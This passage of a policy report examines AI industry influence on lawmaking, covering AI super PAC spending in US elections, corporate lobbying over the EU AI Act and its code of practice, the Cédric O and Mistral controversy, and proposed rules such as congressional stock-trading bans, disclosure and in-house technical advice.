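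Many candidates evidently believed this. Bores said in his concession speech that "a handful of oligarchs" had decided to make an example of the race. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before he won his Senate race. Michael Scherer of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), expects the party's hostility to last into the 2028 presidential campaign. An attack by Leading the Future could now help a Democrat in a primary.

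In early October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as an admission of failure. Altman was well placed to know, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors. But he also had a reason to say it, because OpenAI employees had objected to the donations. According to Hashim and Irwin, their protests led Brockman to withdraw another $25 million. Altman's remark also doesn't settle whether the threat worked, since a campaign can fail to win elections and still make some legislators more cautious.

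The donors' behavior is stronger evidence than the remark, because people who thought they were frightening Congress would probably have kept giving. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving it money. Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their support might hurt candidates more than it helped.

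Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. Hashim and Irwin expect it to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. That could make it a greater threat to Republicans who want to regulate AI, but an openly Republican group would have little influence in Democratic primaries like the one in Manhattan.

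## Lobbying over the European AI Act

Companies lobbied hard over the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI systems ranging from hiring software to frontier models, and they won some of the changes they wanted. The EU has no super PACs like Leading the Future, and attack ads against one member of the European Parliament would achieve little because voters choose most members from party lists.

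The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each drew up amendments and then negotiated a final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's draft banned a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most other AI alone. It had no special rules for general-purpose models. Members of the Parliament were debating how to treat such models by the summer of 2022, and the debate intensified after ChatGPT appeared that November.

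### Meetings and lobbying budgets

Most figures on lobbying over the AI Act come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Members of the European Parliament reported another 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry, compared with 56% in 2019–2022.

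The group searched 12,924 meetings that members of the Parliament had registered by October 12, 2023, and kept those whose description mentioned AI. The real number of AI meetings was probably higher, because the search missed any listed under a vaguer title and because only committee chairs and the members steering a bill had to publish their meetings at the time.

Industry's share of the Commission meetings is close to its share of AI lobbying relationships in Washington, which Public Citizen put at 82%. Both figures combine companies with different aims, such as OpenAI and a small firm that builds on its models and wants it to carry the legal burden.

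The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. It has since reached €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). These totals cover privacy, competition and every other digital issue as well as AI. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. For comparison, Meta alone spent $13 million on US federal lobbying in two quarters of 2026.

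In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that "other stakeholders" heavily outweighed model developers in the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models. Google was right about the headcount, since about 1,000 people could comment on the code and only a few dozen companies build such models. But headcount is a poor measure of influence if some participants get private workshops and others get a place in a large online meeting.

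### The 2023 dispute over general-purpose models

In March 2023 the two members steering the Act through the Parliament proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members reported 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other. By June the Parliament had settled on lighter duties for "foundation models", then the term for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory suggests that lobbying caused the change. It may have, but companies would have sought meetings about such a broad proposal whether or not they could influence it, and the conservative member Axel Voss was already objecting that it would cover harmless activities.

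Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of the companies' written requests from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules. The US Congress is exempt from the equivalent American law. Meta had sent national governments a 134-page table in the format of the negotiators' own working document, with Meta's wording in the column where negotiators would record their agreed text.

On October 13 Microsoft urged governments to regulate only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside information. That is plausible, but Google had made a similar argument in early September, so Microsoft may not have needed a leak.

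In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three countries' resistance. Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the main requests with the final Act.

| Request in 2023 | Made by | Final Act |
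|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy | Binding duties, though following a code can show compliance |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| No mention of independent experts | Microsoft | Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, but may do so themselves |
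| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta | Developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Report "energy efficiency", not "environmental impact" | Microsoft | Developers must document energy use |
| Notices about AI only for images, audio and video | Microsoft | Chatbots must also tell users that they are AI, unless it is obvious |

The companies got their way on independent experts and mostly on environmental reporting, but they failed to prevent binding rules, which mattered more. The Act's threshold for extra duties is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, says that the December deal severely watered down most of the obligations. That is a fair description for smaller models,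 because the Parliament would have made developers of all foundation models deal with foreseeable risks to health, rights and the environment, while the final Act requires risk reduction only above the threshold.

### Cédric O and Mistral

That threshold suited Mistral, a French start-up whose models in late 2023 were probably well below it. Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. He had become a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023 through his consulting firm.

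Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says that O played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models. French senators criticized his influence in December 2023 (PYMNTS, *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations*, 2023). As a minister, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe's rules then differed from America's, a remark his critics like to quote (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). At Mistral, he wrote that the Act's rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organize an open letter from 150 European companies opposing those rules.

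O answered the charge under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), records him saying that his positions had not changed at all. He said he had always thought Europe too fearful of innovation, and that he supported strict rules for risky uses of AI but not for the technology itself. He added that the rules he opposed entered the text only in September 2023, long after he left government.

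His distinction between uses and technology is real and can reconcile the two statements. He also told the inquiry that he regretted the later delay of the Act's high-risk rules, although those rules would burden his new company, which makes educational AI for children. His dates are less convincing. The Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models in June 2023, and he attacked them in his open letter that same month. He may have meant the threshold based on computing power, which came later. Either way, he never had to take a position on these rules as a minister, so his record in office can't show whether the shares changed his mind.

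Press accounts have overstated what French ethics rules forbade. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reported that France's transparency authority, the HATVP, had banned him from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector. The HATVP's decision, *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), was narrower. It barred him from investing in or advising companies he had overseen in office, which could not include Mistral because the company did not exist yet. It also barred him from approaching the economy and digital ministries until May 2025 and, for three years, from approaching ministers who had served alongside him. It did not mention the EU institutions.

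O could therefore lobby in Brussels, but he broke the conditions if he changed the French government's position by talking to the economy ministry. The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). In February 2026 a member of parliament raised the case without naming him. The authority's president, Jean Maïa, replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own conditions, but did not say whether O had broken them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026).

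O had a clearer conflict of interest when he sat on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI while he held Mistral shares. Mistral's chief executive and representatives of Google and Meta were also members, so the government had at least openly chosen to hear from the industry.

France might have taken the same position without the former minister's lobbying. Its public investment bank had invested in Mistral's first funding round, and the government hoped the company would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. Germany had a similar hope for its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. A government that wants a national champion already has a reason to oppose costly rules, but a former minister can advise it on which ones to oppose.

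American companies could also benefit from that argument. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, as MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported.

### The code of practice

The Act left the details of the duties on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simple way to show that they comply with the law. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code, and they began work in September 2024.

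Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, but about 350 other organizations did not. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organizers told them only minor changes were still possible.

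Meeting developers separately can be justified, since only they know how their tests work and what complying with a given duty would cost. But that doesn't explain why the organizers would withhold the minutes.

The Commission also hired three outside organizations to help run the process. One, the consultancy Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third was a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose corporate members include all the large technology companies and pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

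According to insiders, the three consultancies prepared meetings and summarized written comments for the drafters. Condensing hundreds of comments can easily make one side's objections look more important, but nobody has published a distorted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that the ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants' advice. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing client privacy, and the other two did not respond. In June 2025 the two campaign groups took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

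Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made this change, which is the clearest match between a request and the text. The shared wording shows that the two competitors coordinated, but the drafters also had a legal reason to agree, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and small, simple models can discriminate too.

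Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their comparison in April 2025, three months before the final code, which partly went against what companies wanted. Discrimination is not one of the four risks that the final code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also drops an earlier demand that developers check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others. But it is firmer than the third draft about preventing models from reproducing protected works, and it generally requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models, which companies had resisted.

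A voluntary code gives companies unusual bargaining power because it is worth little if they refuse to sign. One civil society participant said the drafters didn't want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) complains that a few American companies got privileged access near the end of the process. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed, while Meta refused. Scott Wiener faced a weaker version of this problem in California, because he wanted Anthropic's approval for SB 1047 but could pass the bill without it.

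### The delay of the high-risk rules

In July 2025 the Commission rejected companies' calls to delay the Act, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the proposal with lobbying papers from companies and their trade associations, including CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). The table also includes the final law, which the EU published in July 2026.

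| Request | Made by | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after technical standards are ready | CCIA, DigitalEurope | Delay until standards are ready, with latest dates | Fixed delay to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products |
| No public registration of systems that companies have judged not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Accepted | Rejected |
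| Let developers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to detect bias | Google, ITI | Accepted where "necessary" | Accepted where "strictly necessary" |
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Rejected | Rejected |

Companies gained most from the delay. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2026, and the companies they cover gained 16 months. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national governments being slow to set up their enforcement bodies. Both were real problems, and a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

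But companies also help write those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that only 9% of the responsible committee's members come from civil society. Companies on such a committee can benefit from its delays, though there is no evidence that any company caused them.

The Commission's agreement with trade associations did not decide the outcome on the registration rule. The associations persuaded the Commission to propose dropping the duty, or at least wanted it dropped, but the Parliament and national governments put it back. They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. The Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification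 of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups on the right wanted more deregulation.

The law changed less for frontier developers than one might expect from the campaign around it. DLA Piper notes that the duties on general-purpose models remain in place. The high-risk rules mostly cover uses such as hiring, education and policing, so many of the companies that gained more time to comply sell or use systems for these purposes and have never trained a large model.

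### Influence without campaign money

Companies won some similar concessions in Brussels and Sacramento. The AI Act's negotiators left out mandatory independent experts, and California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53. Companies won the European concession without a super PAC, so this kind of success doesn't require campaign money. Technical knowledge, frequent meetings and governments' hopes for their own AI industries are enough to explain most of what happened in Europe, and all three were present in California.

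The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, that campaign money weakens AI laws. The EU, which has less campaign money, has had binding duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, while Congress has passed none. But the EU also regulates privacy more strictly than the United States does, so its voters and officials may simply be more willing to regulate.

American campaign donations may also influence European law indirectly, without any European politician receiving them. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. That April his administration urged the Commission to pause the AI Act. Donations to Trump may have helped companies get this support.

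The companies' threats also differed from those in California, where legislators worried about losing employers. European governments worried about losing access to American models. In 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Such threats may sway legislators even if they never meet a lobbyist.

Germany also lets companies give unlimited sums to national parties, and its government has a vote in the Council. France has banned corporate donations to parties and candidates since 1995, yet it led the resistance to the rules for general-purpose models, and Germany joined later. Two countries are a very small sample, but both had an AI company to protect, and only Germany allowed companies to donate.

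## Rules proposed to limit conflicts of interest

In Washington, most proposals to limit conflicts of interest concern lawmakers' shares, the easiest financial tie to see. But lawmakers who sell all their shares can still fear a super PAC or rely on a company's lobbyists to explain a technical bill. A ban on owning shares could therefore be good ethics policy but have little effect on AI law.

### Bans on owning or trading shares

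The Congressional Research Service counted at least 21 measures in the 119th Congress (2025–2026) that would limit what members may own or trade. They differ most on whether members could keep the shares they already have. All five bills in the table cover spouses and dependent children, and a few others extend to siblings, parents or children-in-law.

| Bill | Shares already owned | Blind trusts | Penalty | Status on December 5, 2026 |
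|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONEST Act (S. 1498) | Members must sell | Not allowed | One month's pay or 10% of each unsold investment, whichever is greater | A Senate committee approved it in July 2025; no floor vote |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act (H.R. 5106) | Members must sell | Not allowed | At least 10% of the investment, plus any profit | No committee hearing |
| Bipartisan Restoring Faith in Government Act (H.R. 253) | Members must sell or use a blind trust | Allowed | Up to $50,000 | No floor vote |
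| TRUST in Congress Act (H.R. 396) | Members must use a blind trust | Required | None listed | No floor vote |
| Stop Insider Trading Act (H.R. 7008) | Members may keep them but not buy more | Not required | $2,000 or 10% of the trade, whichever is greater, plus any gain | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |

The Stop Insider Trading Act, the weakest of these bills, got furthest. The House passed it 232–198 in July 2026, after Republicans had added a photo ID requirement for voters (Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House*, 2026). A stricter bipartisan bill, H.R. 5106, had collapsed when Democratic leaders insisted that any ban also cover the president and vice president. In September the Senate failed to take up the House bill, voting 53–47 in favor when 60 votes were needed (Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate*, 2026).

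After losing the midterms, Republicans tried again to restrict congressional stock trading. They pulled a vote on a reintroduced bill on December 1 because some of their own members thought it too weak (Griffiths, *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, 2026). A version released on December 4 also covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court, and the House is due to vote on it the following week (ABC News, *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, has promised a broader ban.

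A ban on buying shares mainly prevents members of Congress from trading on secret information. It does much less to limit conflicts of interest, because a member who already owns Nvidia stock can still profit from a vote. Under the Stop Insider Trading Act, Nancy Pelosi's husband could have kept all of the $16 million to $80 million in technology investments that critics cited during the debate over SB 1047. H.R. 5106 would have made him sell, though Pelosi might well have opposed SB 1047 anyway.

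The Stop Insider Trading Act would have stopped four senators' households from buying Google stock in May 2025, but those senators voted against the moratorium on state AI laws despite these holdings. The act might not have stopped Rep. Lisa McClain's husband from buying private stock in xAI, since CBS News' *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress* (2026) describes the ban as covering publicly traded stocks. That would be a serious gap, because a frontier AI bill could regulate xAI directly.

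Extending the ban to the president would probably affect AI policy more than applying it to members of Congress. President Trump can loosen chip export controls by himself, and his accounts bought Nvidia stock a week before his administration loosened them. The December version would prohibit such purchases but apparently let him keep what he already owns.

Forcing members to sell their investments can leave them with a large tax bill, although Congress could let them postpone the tax, as executive officials who have to sell usually can. A ban might also deter people from running, including engineers with shares in AI companies, a kind of candidate Congress lacks. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would be deterred. The HONEST Act reduces the problem by exempting stakes in small businesses and a spouse's pay, so a member married to a Google engineer could apparently keep Google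 shares the engineer received as salary. This exemption is fair to the spouse but leaves the member's conflict of interest in place.

The bills generally let members hold diversified funds, which addresses much of the concern in the House Ethics Manual about stripping members of their "worldly goods". If Nvidia makes up 8% of a fund, a member who moves $1 million from Nvidia stock into the fund still has $80,000 in Nvidia. That conflict is much smaller, and most people with retirement savings have a similar one.

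### Recusal from votes

Members could instead keep their shares and abstain from votes that affect those holdings. Executive officials already face a similar rule under section 208, but someone else in the agency can usually take over their work, while nobody can vote in a House member's place. If every member whose household owns AI shares had to abstain from a vote on the FRONTIER Act, about a fifth of Congress would not vote, and their constituents would have less say on AI than everyone else.

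Recusal could also decide close votes almost at random. The House passed the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium 215–214. If one Republican supporter had recused themselves for owning Microsoft shares, the vote would have been a tie and the whole bill would have failed. If a Democratic opponent had recused themselves too, the bill would have passed. In the California Assembly, where not voting helps to defeat a bill, recusal from SB 1047 would in effect have been a vote against it.

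A better version of the rule would bar members with large stakes in an industry from leading work on it but still let them vote. House Democrats could have chosen someone other than Josh Gottheimer, a former Microsoft executive, to co-chair their AI commission, and his New Jersey constituents would have lost very little. The commission would have lost his knowledge of the industry, but it could still have asked for his advice.

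### Faster and more exact disclosure

Members of Congress now have up to 45 days to report a trade. A senator whose household bought Google stock on May 20, 2025, could have waited until July 4 to report it, three days after the Senate voted on the moratorium. With a one-week deadline, reporters could have asked about the purchase before the vote. Requiring exact values would also help, since members now report only ranges, which put the Pelosi household's AI investments anywhere between $28.4 million and $134.9 million. Brokers already produce exact statements, so the main drawback would be less privacy for members. But stricter deadlines would achieve little without enforcement, and Roll Call reports that the government rarely enforces the existing law.

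Stronger disclosure rules could also cover super PACs, whose spending Congress can't simply limit. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent election spending, including by corporations, but it upheld disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center wants more transparency about donors and stricter enforcement of the rules separating super PACs from candidates, but it argues that only overturning the legal framework for unlimited spending would solve the problem.

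The Campaign Legal Center also says that AI super PACs are evading existing rules. In a May 2026 complaint to the Federal Election Commission, it alleged that Think Big and American Mission, two super PACs in the Leading the Future network, had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total that year, to two Delaware companies that were registered on the same day and used mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

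Knowing who makes the ads matters because a firm that works for both a super PAC and a candidate could pass information between them. But that knowledge would have done little for Alex Bores, because Leading the Future openly announced that it was attacking him, and the attack could frighten other legislators only if they knew who was behind it.

If advocacy groups must name all their donors, people who support unpopular causes may stop giving for fear of harassment. In 1958 the Supreme Court protected the NAACP's membership list from the state of Alabama for this reason. A high reporting threshold would reduce that risk by exempting small donors, and someone who gives $100 to a nonprofit is unlikely to change AI policy.

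### Pledges to refuse AI money

Some campaigners ask candidates to refuse help that the law can't forbid. In April, Tech Oversight (2026) urged members of Congress to reject support from "Trump-connected AI Super PACs". QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by organizers who earlier promoted a ChatGPT boycott, has gathered more than 50 groups behind a pledge to reject the Leading the Future network. Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Reps. Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York have signed it. The related petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, also asks politicians to condemn the network publicly.

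Signing the pledge may help candidates politically. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October poll in which voters in key states viewed AI campaign money as more toxic than money from the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. If that is right, candidates give up little by signing, and the pledge is weak evidence of their independence.

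Super PACs can't give money to candidates, so candidates have nothing to return. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that Rep. Val Hoyle won the network's endorsement after filling out a questionnaire from its nonprofit, Build American AI. Her office later said there were "no finances to necessarily reject", despite $292,419 in publicly disclosed super PAC spending. A stricter pledge against super PAC support could bar candidates from answering such questionnaires and require them to publicly ask the group to stop spending.

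Candidates can also agree to penalties for outside spending that helps them. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that whoever benefited from an outside group's ad would give half its cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. Outside groups largely stayed off the air. Such a pledge requires both candidates to agree, and a hostile group could run ads supporting a candidate just to trigger the penalty.

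The AI pledge is also one-sided, because it targets Leading the Future but leaves candidates free to accept help from Public First. QuitGPT defends this choice by calling Leading the Future the largest and worst of the AI super PACs. Singling out one group is a reasonable way to oppose a political enemy, but a conflict-of-interest rule would also have to apply to Anthropic's money.

### Staff travel and meeting logs

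The Austin trip was possible because House travel rules treat a trade association and its affiliated nonprofit separately. The House could treat the two as one organization, which would have limited the trip to about a day. If aides need to see data centers, Congress could pay. Sending a dozen aides at an assumed $2,000 each would cost $24,000, far less than the cost of a badly drafted law. The same reasoning would favor paying technical fellows with public money rather than through a foundation with views on AI policy.

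Travel limits don't affect ordinary meetings in Washington, which are far more common. Lawmakers could publish a log of whom they and their senior aides met, which bill they discussed, and any wording a visitor asked them to adopt. The wording matters most, because researchers could compare it with amendments instead of relying on whichever letters become public.

Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act would have been a good test of a log, which might have shown whether a company asked for California's wording or her own staff suggested it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* notes that she was reportedly considering a weaker bill shortly after Think Big began a $118,350 ad campaign against Bores. She had to decide on the bill around then anyway, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the ads influenced her.

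Lobbyists could get around a log by making suggestions over the phone or at a party. A log could also expose an employee who privately warns a legislator about a dangerous model, so it would need an exception for whistleblowers. Keeping the log would add paperwork for small offices, though an aide who has already arranged a meeting can record it in a minute or two.

### Experts with undisclosed interests

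Legislators also rely on academics, some of whom have their own companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. The 2024 article argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of its seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. One of those four was Fei-Fei Li, whom opponents of SB 1047 often cited.

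Casper and colleagues object that a policymaker might have read the article very differently with this information. They also argue that a government that waits for strong evidence may never get it, because companies decide what to publish about their own models and some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation, and quote the California members' letter against SB 1047 alongside statements from those older debates. They propose passing rules that produce evidence, such as transparency requirements, before settling on more restrictive ones.

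In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note didn't name the companies, so readers still couldn't tell which authors might gain from which laws.

The disclosure complaint is hard to answer, since naming an affiliation takes one line. The tobacco comparison is weaker, because people who want to delay a law and people who want a good one can both ask for evidence in similar words. Li later helped lead the California working group that called for transparency rules, which is roughly what Casper and colleagues want. That doesn't fit the idea that she used the demand for evidence to prevent regulation, although her group barely discussed liability.

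Disclosing Li's startup and its investors might have led Pelosi to seek a second opinion before citing her against SB 1047, though it wouldn't have made Li wrong about academic research. The same disclosure rule should apply to researchers who support safety bills, including those paid by a foundation that campaigns for those bills.

### Who gives evidence to regulators

Tran and colleagues, whose November 2026 study found that businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters, also identified where the evidence came from. They started with 13,698 comments in AI proceedings that had led to a government response, and removed mass mailings, files they couldn't read and comments shorter than two pages. They then used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664 comments. When they tested the model against comments they had labeled by hand, about four in five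 of the citations it extracted were correct.

The table shows their estimates for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Research articles cited compared with a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 8.2 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (not a clear difference) |
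| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, mostly to websites, while a university comment had nearly ten. Trade associations cited laws and government documents much more often than businesses did, so companies may leave the legal arguments to their associations.

Tran and colleagues also looked for commenters who cited their own organization's work. Businesses didn't do this reliably more often than other commenters. Thirty-eight organizations accounted for 55% of the self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. A rule requiring commenters to identify research they had produced or paid for would therefore affect civil society groups and universities as well as businesses.

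The study's "website" category mixes news articles with technical reports that companies publish on their own sites, so the study may understate how much technical material businesses supply. The "business" category covers every kind of company, not only AI developers. Still, the results suggest that agencies already receive plenty of research from sources outside industry, but they may lack enough staff to judge it or access to evidence that companies keep private.

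### Technical advice inside the legislature

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice. The office wrote reports on subjects from nuclear weapons to computers until Congress closed it in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year. That is over $40 million a year in today's money, a little more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does some of the same work.

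In Hall and Deardorff's terms, an in-house adviser is a subsidy available to every legislator, including those no company wants to help. This could have mattered in the debate over SB 1047, when Zoe Lofgren and Scott Wiener disagreed about whether his $10 million threshold protected developers of open models that other people modified. An engineer on the public payroll could have told both of them how little it costs to remove a model's safeguards, and Wiener might have changed the threshold before the dispute reached the governor.

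Advisers would still depend on companies for information about unreleased models, so they would be much more useful if laws also required incident reports and safety plans. Some would leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they had studied, creating another revolving door. The old office often took more than a year to finish a major report, but the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act rewrote its main provisions in seven weeks. A small team that answers legislators' questions within days would probably help more with AI bills than another office writing long studies.

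No ethics rule would or should remove a legislator's concern for local jobs. Ro Khanna would still represent Nvidia's employees if his family sold all its shares. But in-house economists could estimate how many jobs a bill threatened, which neither Lofgren nor Wiener did in 2024.
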